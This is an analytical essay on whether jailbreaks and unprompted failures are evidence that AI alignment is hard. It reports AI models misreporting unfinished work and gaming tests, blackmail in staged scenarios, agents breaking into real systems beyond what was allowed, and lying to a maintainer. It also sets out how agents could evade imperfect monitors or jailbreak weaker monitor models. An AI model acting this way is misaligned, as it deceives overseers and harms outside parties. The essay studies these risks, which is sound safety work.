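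Even where symmetry holds, whoever trains the model last has the advantage. With a closed model, that is normally the developer, who can repair the damage after noticing it, but with an open-weight model it can be anyone. The misaligned versions of GPT-4o were easy to notice because they gave openly malicious answers. A model that concealed its misalignment might never get the training needed to repair it.

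### Drifting back to earlier behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that it is easier to train a model out of good behaviour than into it. They trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. The models deteriorated quickly at first, then more slowly as they approached the behaviour they had learned in pre-training. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in those with more pre-training, although the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion weights.

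One explanation is that a model best retains what it learned from the most data. In this theory, a small amount of new training disturbs the effect of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pre-training used a thousand times as much data as safety training, new training would change the effect of safety training about a thousand times as fast as the effect of pre-training.

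This need not mean that models prefer bad behaviour. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The quick repairs of GPT-4o may even fit their theory. OpenAI had trained it extensively as a well-behaved assistant before anyone added the 6,000 bad examples, so the repairs would have returned it to its more established behaviour.

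If Ji and colleagues are right, brief safety training at the end of a model's training will always be fragile. They think cleaning the pre-training data would make good behaviour more durable, but consider it too expensive.

### The alignment paradox

*The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, makes the more troubling claim that better aligned models may be easier to misalign. A model needs a clear distinction between good and bad to behave well, but the column argues that a clearer distinction is easier for an attacker to reverse without damaging the model's other abilities. The column gives examples but no measurements. It also cites Wolf and colleagues as showing that attackers can amplify any remaining misalignment "arbitrarily much", which repeats the forum reader's mistake.

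Wolf's theory allows for a version of the paradox. In it, an attack needs roughly log(1/*α*)/*β* sentences to make the model misbehave. Safety training lengthens the attack by making *α* smaller, but it may also make the bad part easier to distinguish, which increases *β* and shortens the attack. In preliminary tests, *β* was about five times as large in a safety-trained Llama model as in its base model.

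Suppose a base model has *α* at one in 100 and *β* at 4, so that about 1.2 sentences are enough to turn it to bad behaviour. If training raises *β* to 20, the model becomes harder to turn only if *α* also falls below about one in ten billion. These starting values are invented. Wolf and colleagues leave as an open conjecture whether human feedback makes bad behaviour easier to reach.

Experiments on retraining give mixed evidence for the paradox that safety training makes models easier to misalign. Ji and colleagues found that models with more good training behaved worse after the same bad training, which supports the paradox. But Betley and colleagues trained both base models and safety-trained models on insecure code and found more misalignment in the base models. They warn that this difference may not hold for other models. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward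 bad answers, models without safety training also became more misaligned than those with it. When they trained on written examples instead, safety training made no meaningful difference. The paradox may therefore be real for some models and methods, but safety training doesn't generally make models easier to misalign.

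## Failures that occur without an attacker

If a model misled a user who only wanted some code written, that would be an unprompted failure, one that appears in ordinary work when nobody is trying to cause it. An elicited failure, such as a jailbreak, appears because a tester or attacker worked to produce it. Some people dismiss jailbreaks as evidence about misalignment for that reason, but their objection doesn't apply to unprompted failures.

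In a jailbreak, a hostile user supplies the harmful aim and a way past the safeguards. In ordinary work, the user supplies only a task. Many failures fall between these two, such as those in staged scenarios, where researchers build a situation in which misbehaviour would be useful and leave the choice to the model. The less people contribute to a failure, the more of it is due to the model and its training.

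### Staged temptations

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues had models act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave them an objective. In one scenario, the model learned from an email that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. MIRI quotes their finding that, in at least some cases, models from every developer "resorted to malicious insider behaviors", including blackmailing officials and leaking secrets to competitors, when that was the only way to achieve their goals or avoid being replaced. In an even more artificial version, most of the models were willing to take deliberate steps that would lead to someone's death.

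The results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in a real office. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that much research of this kind repeats the mistakes of an earlier field. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously.

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, apparently inventing the phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the signs they hoped to see.

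Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

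They also want more control conditions. When researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then tell it to shut down, it sometimes keeps working, which can look like self-preservation. A control could give the model conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as much, the shutdown test would show only that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently. The designers of the blackmail scenario acknowledged in supplementary material that it closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

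One reply is that a single example can establish a worst case, and worst cases are what people fear. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and that only a pattern of calls could show which. This is a good answer to claims about a model's motives. But developers presumably don't want their models to blackmail anyone, even under pressure, so the experiment shows that training fell short whatever the motive, though it gives little idea of how far.

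Another of their arguments is that a model is like an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he will behave off stage. The comparison holds only if the model, like the actor, can detect when the role has ended.

### Tests that reached real computers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. A later search found a fourth incident, and Anthropic published an assessment of all four in September. Nobody had been trying to make the models attack outsiders. But these weren't ordinary tasks, because the tests asked the models to hack and ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

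Each model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target in a fictional scenario. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages for threats.

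Mythos 5 wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated. At one point it wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that this was probably a simulation and continued.

Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since the instructions had told the model that it had no internet access, while the copies saw the evidence without that context. Nobody asked the model during the run whether the systems were real, but this explains little of the gap, because the model volunteered the wrong answer after 72%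 of its actions.

The model's behavior in a second experiment is harder to excuse. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to the upload and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays whether or not the signs were added. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading to the real site.

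The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, which had nearly the same name as the fictional target, but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model always conceded that its actions weren't allowed. An unreleased research model stopped after recognising a real company's name, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run.

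In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that reading, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now describes two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, so the incidents are poor evidence that the models had secret plans.

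The configuration error can't explain all of this behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

Still, the worst incident is weaker evidence that alignment is hard than it first appears, because Anthropic had part of a remedy and didn't use it. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries. In one such task, the model can't succeed legitimately and earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now thinks that leaving out this training was a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of the training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against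 4.1 for the released model. A pessimist can reply that Anthropic made this choice because its own tests showed only a small difference between the versions, and that none of its checks before release indicated misalignment this severe.

### Ordinary work

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes failures that involved no trick or temptation. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult programming and research tasks. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear.

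In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up computers and saw errors showing it had failed, but reported that the setup was done.

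When Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had done everything it was instructed to do, it typically admitted readily that it hadn't. That is better than lying, but it suggests the model could have written an honest report in the first place.

Greenblatt admits that he often can't tell misalignment from a lack of ability. A model might be able to spot an omission when asked about it but not think to check, much as people overlook mistakes in their own writing. The direction of the errors may help distinguish the two. If innocent mistakes were equally likely to make the work look better or worse, the chance of ten flattering ones in a row would be about one in a thousand. Greenblatt almost never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its work. But ordinary overconfidence also produces errors in one direction, so the pattern doesn't establish misalignment.

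Greenblatt suspects that the models have a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training, which rewarded work that looked successful when tasks were hard to check. He doesn't think the models have coherent hidden goals or are sabotaging anything.

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes applies here too. Greenblatt was one user pushing models to their limits, often letting them run for long periods without human supervision. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see fewer problems. He saw models cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he isn't sure how far that generalises.

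### Pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose only goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart and applies it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run.

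Researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

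| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. The documents don't seem to have caused its dishonesty, since it broke the promise about as often before seeing any of them.

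This scenario is also staged, and in some ways stranger than the blackmail experiment, but it has the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Both copies faced the same task under the same pressure, so the pressure can't explain why they behaved differently. In separate tests of programming style, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The later versions were therefore not just more responsive to any authority the documents mentioned.

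The evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks, so it can't show how a finished product would behave. But it makes Greenblatt's explanation more plausible, because it shows that a model can become more focused on its score as training continues.

The study also suggests why such a fault might be hard to remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, warns that training against bad behaviour may only change what a model believes the grader rewards. The model would then misbehave less often in tests but seek a high score as much as before. Jailbreaks give no comparable reason to suspect that an apparent fix is misleading.

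### Which failures say more

An unprompted failure is usually better evidence of what a model pursues than a jailbreak is, because no attacker supplied the aim. It also depends less on how hard people searched. A red team may make thousands of attempts before it succeeds, whereas Greenblatt encountered failures while doing his ordinary work.

People still notice unprompted failures selectively. With enough users, even very rare failures will happen often, and reports of the most striking ones will spread. Other failures go unnoticed because the model's account of its work is convincing. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning about being in a simulation. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were often misled by another model's account of its work.

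The same failure can look negligible or alarming depending on the denominator. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it had already identified, which works out at one for every 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. When Anthropic simulated a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. A fixed test would probably have given a lower figure, because the program running the simulation was designed to actively draw out bad behaviour. The model was also correct this time when it concluded that its surroundings were fake.

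Optimists can point to how quickly newer models improved. In the same simulation, the rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In another set of simulated tasks, which could be completed only by probing or breaking out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely while it trained the newer models, so some of the progress seems to have come from more general improvements in training.

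The hacking results are less encouraging when compared with those of some older models. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, lower than either of the newest models, though Opus 4.8 had a higher rate, at 39%. Anthropic cautions against using this test to rank models precisely.

### What would make the evidence stronger

The most useful missing figure is the rate of such failures across all uses, or a random sample of them. Anthropic has published a similar figure for training, where an automated classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's early episodes and 2.0% of its late ones for mild forms of biased reasoning. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing. A comparable figure for customers' work, broken down by how hard the result is to check, would show whether Greenblatt's experience is typical.

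Predictions made in advance would also help, because nobody can choose them to fit the failures that became famous. Greenblatt makes forecasts for tasks as close to the limits of future models as his were to those of Opus 4.6. He gives about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced on such tasks within a year, and about 45% that they will be virtually gone. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good answer is. A big improvement on ordinary programming by April 2027 would therefore fit both his view and an optimist's. The two views differ on the tasks that are hardest to check, where it is also hardest to tell whether a model has failed.

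Failures that persist despite serious attempts to fix them are the best evidence that alignment is hard. Greenblatt tried strict instructions, checklists and AI reviewers. At one point he required Opus 4.5 to state that it had thoroughly completed the task before it could stop, and it sometimes stated this when it wasn't true. He estimated that measures tailored to the worst problems solved about 80% of one and 50% of another. But he was working around the problems without retraining the model, which a developer can do.

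To check a repair, a developer needs a test that the model can't pass just by learning which lapses the grader looks for. Højmark and colleagues' method could provide one, if it still works on more capable models. After the repair, researchers could change what copies of the model believe about the grader and see whether the copies become more or less honest.

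## Whether findings carry over to more capable systems

The test that changed what o3 believed about its grader can help with future models only if it still works on them. The argument from jailbreaks depends on a similar condition, premise 4, which is that the cause of today's failures will persist in advanced systems. If it doesn't persist, the ease of jailbreaking current chatbots is little evidence of how hard it will be to align those systems.

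Doubt about premise 4 weakens the evidence by an amount that can be calculated. In an earlier invented example, testers broke a model within minutes after years of defensive work, which raised a 50% belief that alignment is hard to 75%. The example took for granted that the cause would persist. Suppose someone gives this a probability of *t* and thinks that otherwise the break reveals nothing about advanced systems. If the break was equally likely in both cases, the new belief is

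*t* × 75% + (1 − *t*) × 50%.

The belief rises to 62.5% if *t* is 0.5, but only to 55% if *t* is 0.2. Someone who is confident that advanced AI will be very different from current systems should therefore change their belief very little in response to a jailbreak, however dramatic it is.

### The same training methods

Companies will probably build advanced systems much as they build current ones, by pre-training on human text and then using reinforcement learning. If that method leaves current models with exploitable habits, it may do the same to more capable ones.

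Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that powerful future AI will be built the way language models are. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) replied to optimists who used the behaviour of language models as evidence about such AI. He thought this evidence would be worthless if the most powerful AI turned out to be another kind of program, because different AI algorithms can have essentially nothing in common.

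Byrnes expects a future AI that learns more like a brain does. When a person solves a hard science problem by thinking about it for ten minutes, the brain changes permanently along the way, and the later steps depend on the earlier changes. The weights of the language models he was discussing didn't change while the models worked on a problem. A developer can reset such a model and repeat an experiment exactly, but a system that keeps learning may differ from the one the developer tested. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that the safety of brain-like AI would have more in common with that of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, than with that of language models.

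Belrose replied in the comments that the optimists' arguments don't depend on future AI resembling a language model, and that they hold in a wide range of cases as long as developers align the system by directly optimising its internals and don't have to rely on external incentives. Even if developers could only write prompts, Belrose thought they would be better off than people trying to influence other people, because they could run many controlled experiments.

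Byrnes's objection applies to pessimists as much as to optimists. If the AI that matters has little in common with chatbots, the ease of tricking chatbots is no better as evidence than their good behavior. Belrose's reply also creates a problem for optimists, because developers directly adjusted the weights of current models to make them refuse harmful requests, and people still jailbreak them. If that method's successes carry over to very different systems, its failures probably do too.

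The leading systems are still language models, which makes findings more likely to carry over. But Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, notes in *Alignment is not solved* that reinforcement learning has become a much bigger part of their training since 2022. A jailbreak of the first ChatGPT is therefore weaker evidence about future systems than a jailbreak of a recent agent.

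### Whether capability brings robustness

A more intelligent model trained with the same methods might recognise the tricks that fool current models. In a competition that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Gray Swan AI, more capable models were at most slightly harder to fool. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

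The summary of Davies's talk reports an R² of 0.097 between models' scores on a science test and their resistance to attack. This means that a straight-line relationship with science scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The correlation is the square root of R², about 0.31.

If that correlation comes from about 20 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.66, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Companies that build the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards, which would explain some of the correlation.

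OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not proportionally more robust. More time to reason improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's robustness marginally and o3-mini's hardly at all. These results make it unlikely that robustness simply comes with intelligence. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was better than the best human experts at most things, so the pattern may not hold for much more capable systems.

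Go is a useful test because programs have been far better than any human player for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained other programs solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. These attackers won over 97% of their games even when KataGo looked far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level, yet they lost to amateurs. The same strategy worked on other superhuman programs the attackers had never played, and human experts learned to win with it.

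KataGo had terrible worst-case reliability at Go despite excellent average-case reliability. Go should have been a favourable case for the defender, because every game has an opponent who is trying to win. One would therefore expect a program that wins nearly all its games to have few serious weaknesses.

Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the core vulnerability, even though no human could beat the program in an ordinary game. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) cites later defences, including an update after which KataGo "should be partially resistant" and another team's program that added a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

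The Go results are good evidence that a very capable system can have a flaw that a weak opponent can exploit. They aren't evidence of bad goals, because KataGo was playing to win throughout. KataGo also couldn't question why its opponent was playing so strangely, whereas a general AI could suspect a problem, stop and ask for help. Researchers can afford to train an attacking program with 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but 14% of the computation behind a leading language model would be too expensive for nearly everyone except rival companies and governments. That expense protects a model only until somebody finds an attack that others can copy, as human Go players copied the one against KataGo.

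### When the judge is the target

During training, an AI can learn to exploit vulnerabilities in the programs that supervise it. Some people think vulnerabilities will matter less in advanced systems because companies can keep attackers away from them, but that would not prevent this kind of exploitation.

When answers are hard to check, developers often use another neural network as the judge in reinforcement learning. Any judge makes mistakes, and if it gives high scores to some kind of bad answer, training makes such answers more common, although nobody intended this. Suppose a model at first uses a trick that fools the judge once for every million honest answers, and each round of training raises the odds of the trick by 5%. After about 280 rounds, the model uses the trick as often as it answers honestly.

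Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a mission and pay a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. A simplified version shows the incentive. Let success be worth 1, let *a* be the chance of success within the rules and *b* the chance when breaking them, and let *d* be the chance of getting caught and *F* the penalty. Breaking the rules pays if

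*b* − *d* × *F* > *a*.

If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.9 and *F* is 3, the agent gains on average by committing violations whenever the monitor catches fewer than 20% of them. Training that helps the agent avoid the monitor lowers the detection rate, *d*, so more training can make the agent less safe. Doubling the penalty, *F*, halves the threshold to 10%, but it also gives the agent more to gain from concealment.

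Baum argues that extra alignment training may not solve this, because an agent that can distinguish alignment exercises from real tasks can learn to obey the rules only in the exercises. A better monitor helps, but the monitor and the AI are then competing, and even one failure by the monitor might be unacceptable if the AI is capable enough. Baum analyzes incentives and doesn't measure how often real training produces this behavior, though the argument is consistent with researchers' finding that o3 grew more sensitive to the grader.

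One objection is that training searches for a judge's mistakes differently from a human attacker, because it can only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally. An attacker might find a string of gibberish that fools the judge, but the model would be so unlikely to write that string that no training run would reward it. A judge may therefore be good enough for training even if experts can jailbreak it in an hour. But one that resists every jailbreak might still overrate flattery or confident mistakes, which models often produce. Developers can also look at the highest-scoring answers and correct the judge, if they can recognise a bad answer.

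Jailbreaks are more directly relevant to monitors that watch an AI. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes plans to use weaker but aligned models to monitor stronger ones. A strong model trying to deceive its monitor could write a jailbreak for it. The competition's results suggest that this might be easy, because attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. A company that monitors its newest model with one of its older ones could have both problems. Jailbreaks are good evidence of how hard it is to supervise a misaligned AI this way, but little evidence of how likely developers are to produce one.

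### What a jailbreak doesn't test

A model could resist every jailbreak and still be badly misaligned. Suppose a model aims only for a high score and predicts that graders will penalise harmful answers. It would refuse every forbidden request in the tests, and red teams would report excellent results. More training in spotting lies wouldn't give it better goals. A model could also have good goals and still be easy to fool, and improving its goals wouldn't fix that.

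The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) aims to prevent rogue behaviour even in situations where it would succeed, which the paper calls "dangerous inputs". A chatbot that gives a red team a forbidden recipe has no opportunity to seize power, so the developer can study the failure and try again. One failure on a dangerous input could be a catastrophe, so the developer must rely on evidence from safe situations, and a capable AI might be able to tell those from dangerous ones.

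In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger explains why he thinks the feared difficulties have hardly been tested. One is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. When people can read a transcript and see what went wrong, as they can with most jailbreaks, they have a reliable answer to train towards. They lose it once the work becomes too complicated to follow or the faults too subtle to notice.

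The other difficulty is making sure that a model behaves well for reasons that will still apply where nobody can check. At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger described three ways in which training could go wrong and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of misaligned goals | Estimate in early 2024 | What had happened by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | 5–10% | Models had remained predictors of text, and he lowered the estimate to 1–5% |
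| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | This had occurred, but in forms that were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers had done little of this training |

Hubinger thinks misaligned personas may become harder to detect as models improve. A weak model can play a science fiction villain but is bad at acting as a real superintelligence would. In more capable models, training may favour characters based on the model's predictions of how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned character of that kind could hide much better than one that resorts to obvious blackmail.

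He thinks the greatest danger would come from jobs such as running a company for years, where success requires an AI to plan coherently over a long time and the AI is rewarded for gaining resources and influence. An AI with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to appear aligned, since developers might otherwise change those goals. Once it was pretending to be aligned, training that rewarded only results would create no pressure to change its hidden goals. Jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't test any part of this sequence.

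Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the optimist who had told Hubinger that developers can learn from repeated failures, rejects the last two steps. Most conceivable agents with long-term goals might pretend to be aligned, but developers don't pick agents at random. They start with models that have absorbed human ideas of goodness, and can teach these models early on to accept human correction. They also base rewards on more than results, since other AIs read the model's reasoning and researchers inspect its internal activity. Garriga-Alonso also doubts that a model could learn to play a hidden superintelligence convincingly, since no superintelligence wrote any of its training text.

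### What Leike and Hubinger take from present models

Leike draws a more hopeful conclusion from much the same evidence. In early 2025, he was so nervous about models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning that he wrote an internal memo about it, but he later judged that the memo hadn't aged well. By Anthropic's best measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more aligned than the models the company had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still.

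This measure comes from a kind of red-teaming in which one AI puts the model in a tempting situation and tries to make it misbehave, and a second AI judges the result. Leike's optimism rests partly on elicited failures becoming rarer, so a person who dismisses all elicited failures as irrelevant can't consistently rely on it. The judge is itself a learned model that could make mistakes, and Leike calls the method very imperfect.

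Leike thinks the most important lesson is that simple measures work well. To stop models from resorting to blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic made some example answers, training tasks and data for the program that assigns rewards. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote in January 2026. He adds that it would be just as easy to train an evil version of Claude.

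Leike concludes that models' awareness of being tested has some effect on how aligned they appear, but a small one compared with the progress in alignment, at least for Anthropic's models. His team found that some of Opus 4.5's training data was making it suspect it was being tested, and removed that data. The finished model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. If suspicion had been producing the good behaviour, one would expect the less suspicious model to be more misaligned.

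Leike and Hubinger, who are colleagues, disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. He considers aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem that may be extremely difficult. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones, and made little progress.

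Leike and Hubinger differ over how much of the hard problem human researchers have to solve themselves. Leike still holds that researchers need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and more trustworthy. They could follow its work because it would be in their own field, and the AI could then work out how to align something smarter. Hubinger supports this plan but doesn't expect it to be enough, because making the AI trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems first, and a company in a race might not have time to wait for the AI's answers.

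Recent work supports part of Leike's plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on.

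This directly tested whether repairs carry over to larger models, and they did. But a model 4.7 times as large isn't necessarily far more capable, and public benchmarks had already defined success. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because those benchmarks existed, and they warn that an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed on work that is hard to supervise.

Garriga-Alonso extends Leike's hope to every later generation, arguing that each aligned model can help align the next, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger replied that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. If ability could be measured on a simple scale and rose by 50% per generation, it would go from 100 to 150 and then to 225. The gap would grow from 50 to 75, but the ratio would stay at 1.5. Hubinger's reply is therefore strong if a supervisor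 has to be within a fixed distance of the model it supervises, and weak if a fixed ratio is enough. Nobody has established which is closer to the truth.

The optimism has affected people's career decisions and risk estimates. According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

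The incidents with Claude Mythos 5 came after these assessments. Anthropic's checks had missed how severe the problem was, which fits Hubinger's warning that the next problem may not be the one developers have learned to measure. The newer models' lower rates in most tests fit Leike's view that developers can correct a problem once they have seen it.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was much more pessimistic in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him telling a Toronto audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He thought a takeover was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

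In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, a risk above 10% implies that superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time. That conditional figure is the part that concerns alignment. Someone who expects superintelligence much later could accept it and still put next year's risk near zero.

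Christiano's reasons concern training and oversight more than jailbreaks. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned that training rewards models for high scores, not for wanting to help. Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and a human maintainer got in its way. The agent lied about what it had done and invented another user to pressure the maintainer, all without an attacker having to persuade it.

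He also gives less weight to good test results than Leike does. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that models can notice a test and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. Leike's experiment is evidence that this effect was small in Opus 4.5 in 2025, but it can't show that the effect will stay small as models get better at recognising tests.

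The main disagreement is about time. Leike's plan needs a period in which AIs can do useful alignment research and people can still follow it. Christiano thinks AI could go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which might make that period too short. He also hopes that AIs will find the solution, so his plan is similar to Leike's, but their confidence in it is very different. Patel thinks better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

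Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results are strong evidence that capabilities are advancing quickly. They are weaker evidence that oversight is failing, because a computer can check a formal proof however clever its author is. Few other kinds of work can be checked as reliably.

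### What to look for in coming models

Some findings on later models would help to settle these disagreements.

| Finding | Whose view it would support |
|---|---|
| Models resist new kinds of attack better as they become more capable, even on subjects where companies spend nothing extra on safeguards | People who expect jailbreaks to fade |
| Training that makes a model harder to jailbreak also makes it more honest about its own work | People who treat jailbreaks as evidence about alignment |
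| Models trained on very long business tasks remain honest after the usual simple corrections | Leike |
| Models with that training gather money or access they don't need, and conceal it | Hubinger |
| Weaker AIs reliably find faults that researchers have planted in work too complex for people to check | Garriga-Alonso |

Companies could already test the link between jailbreaks and honesty by training two copies of a model, giving only one extra practice at resisting jailbreaks, and comparing how often each misreports unfinished work. Comparing different companies' models would be less informative, because a careful company may work on both problems separately. If the extra practice made no difference to honesty, jailbreaks and misreporting would probably have different causes, and premise 4 would need evidence other than jailbreaks.

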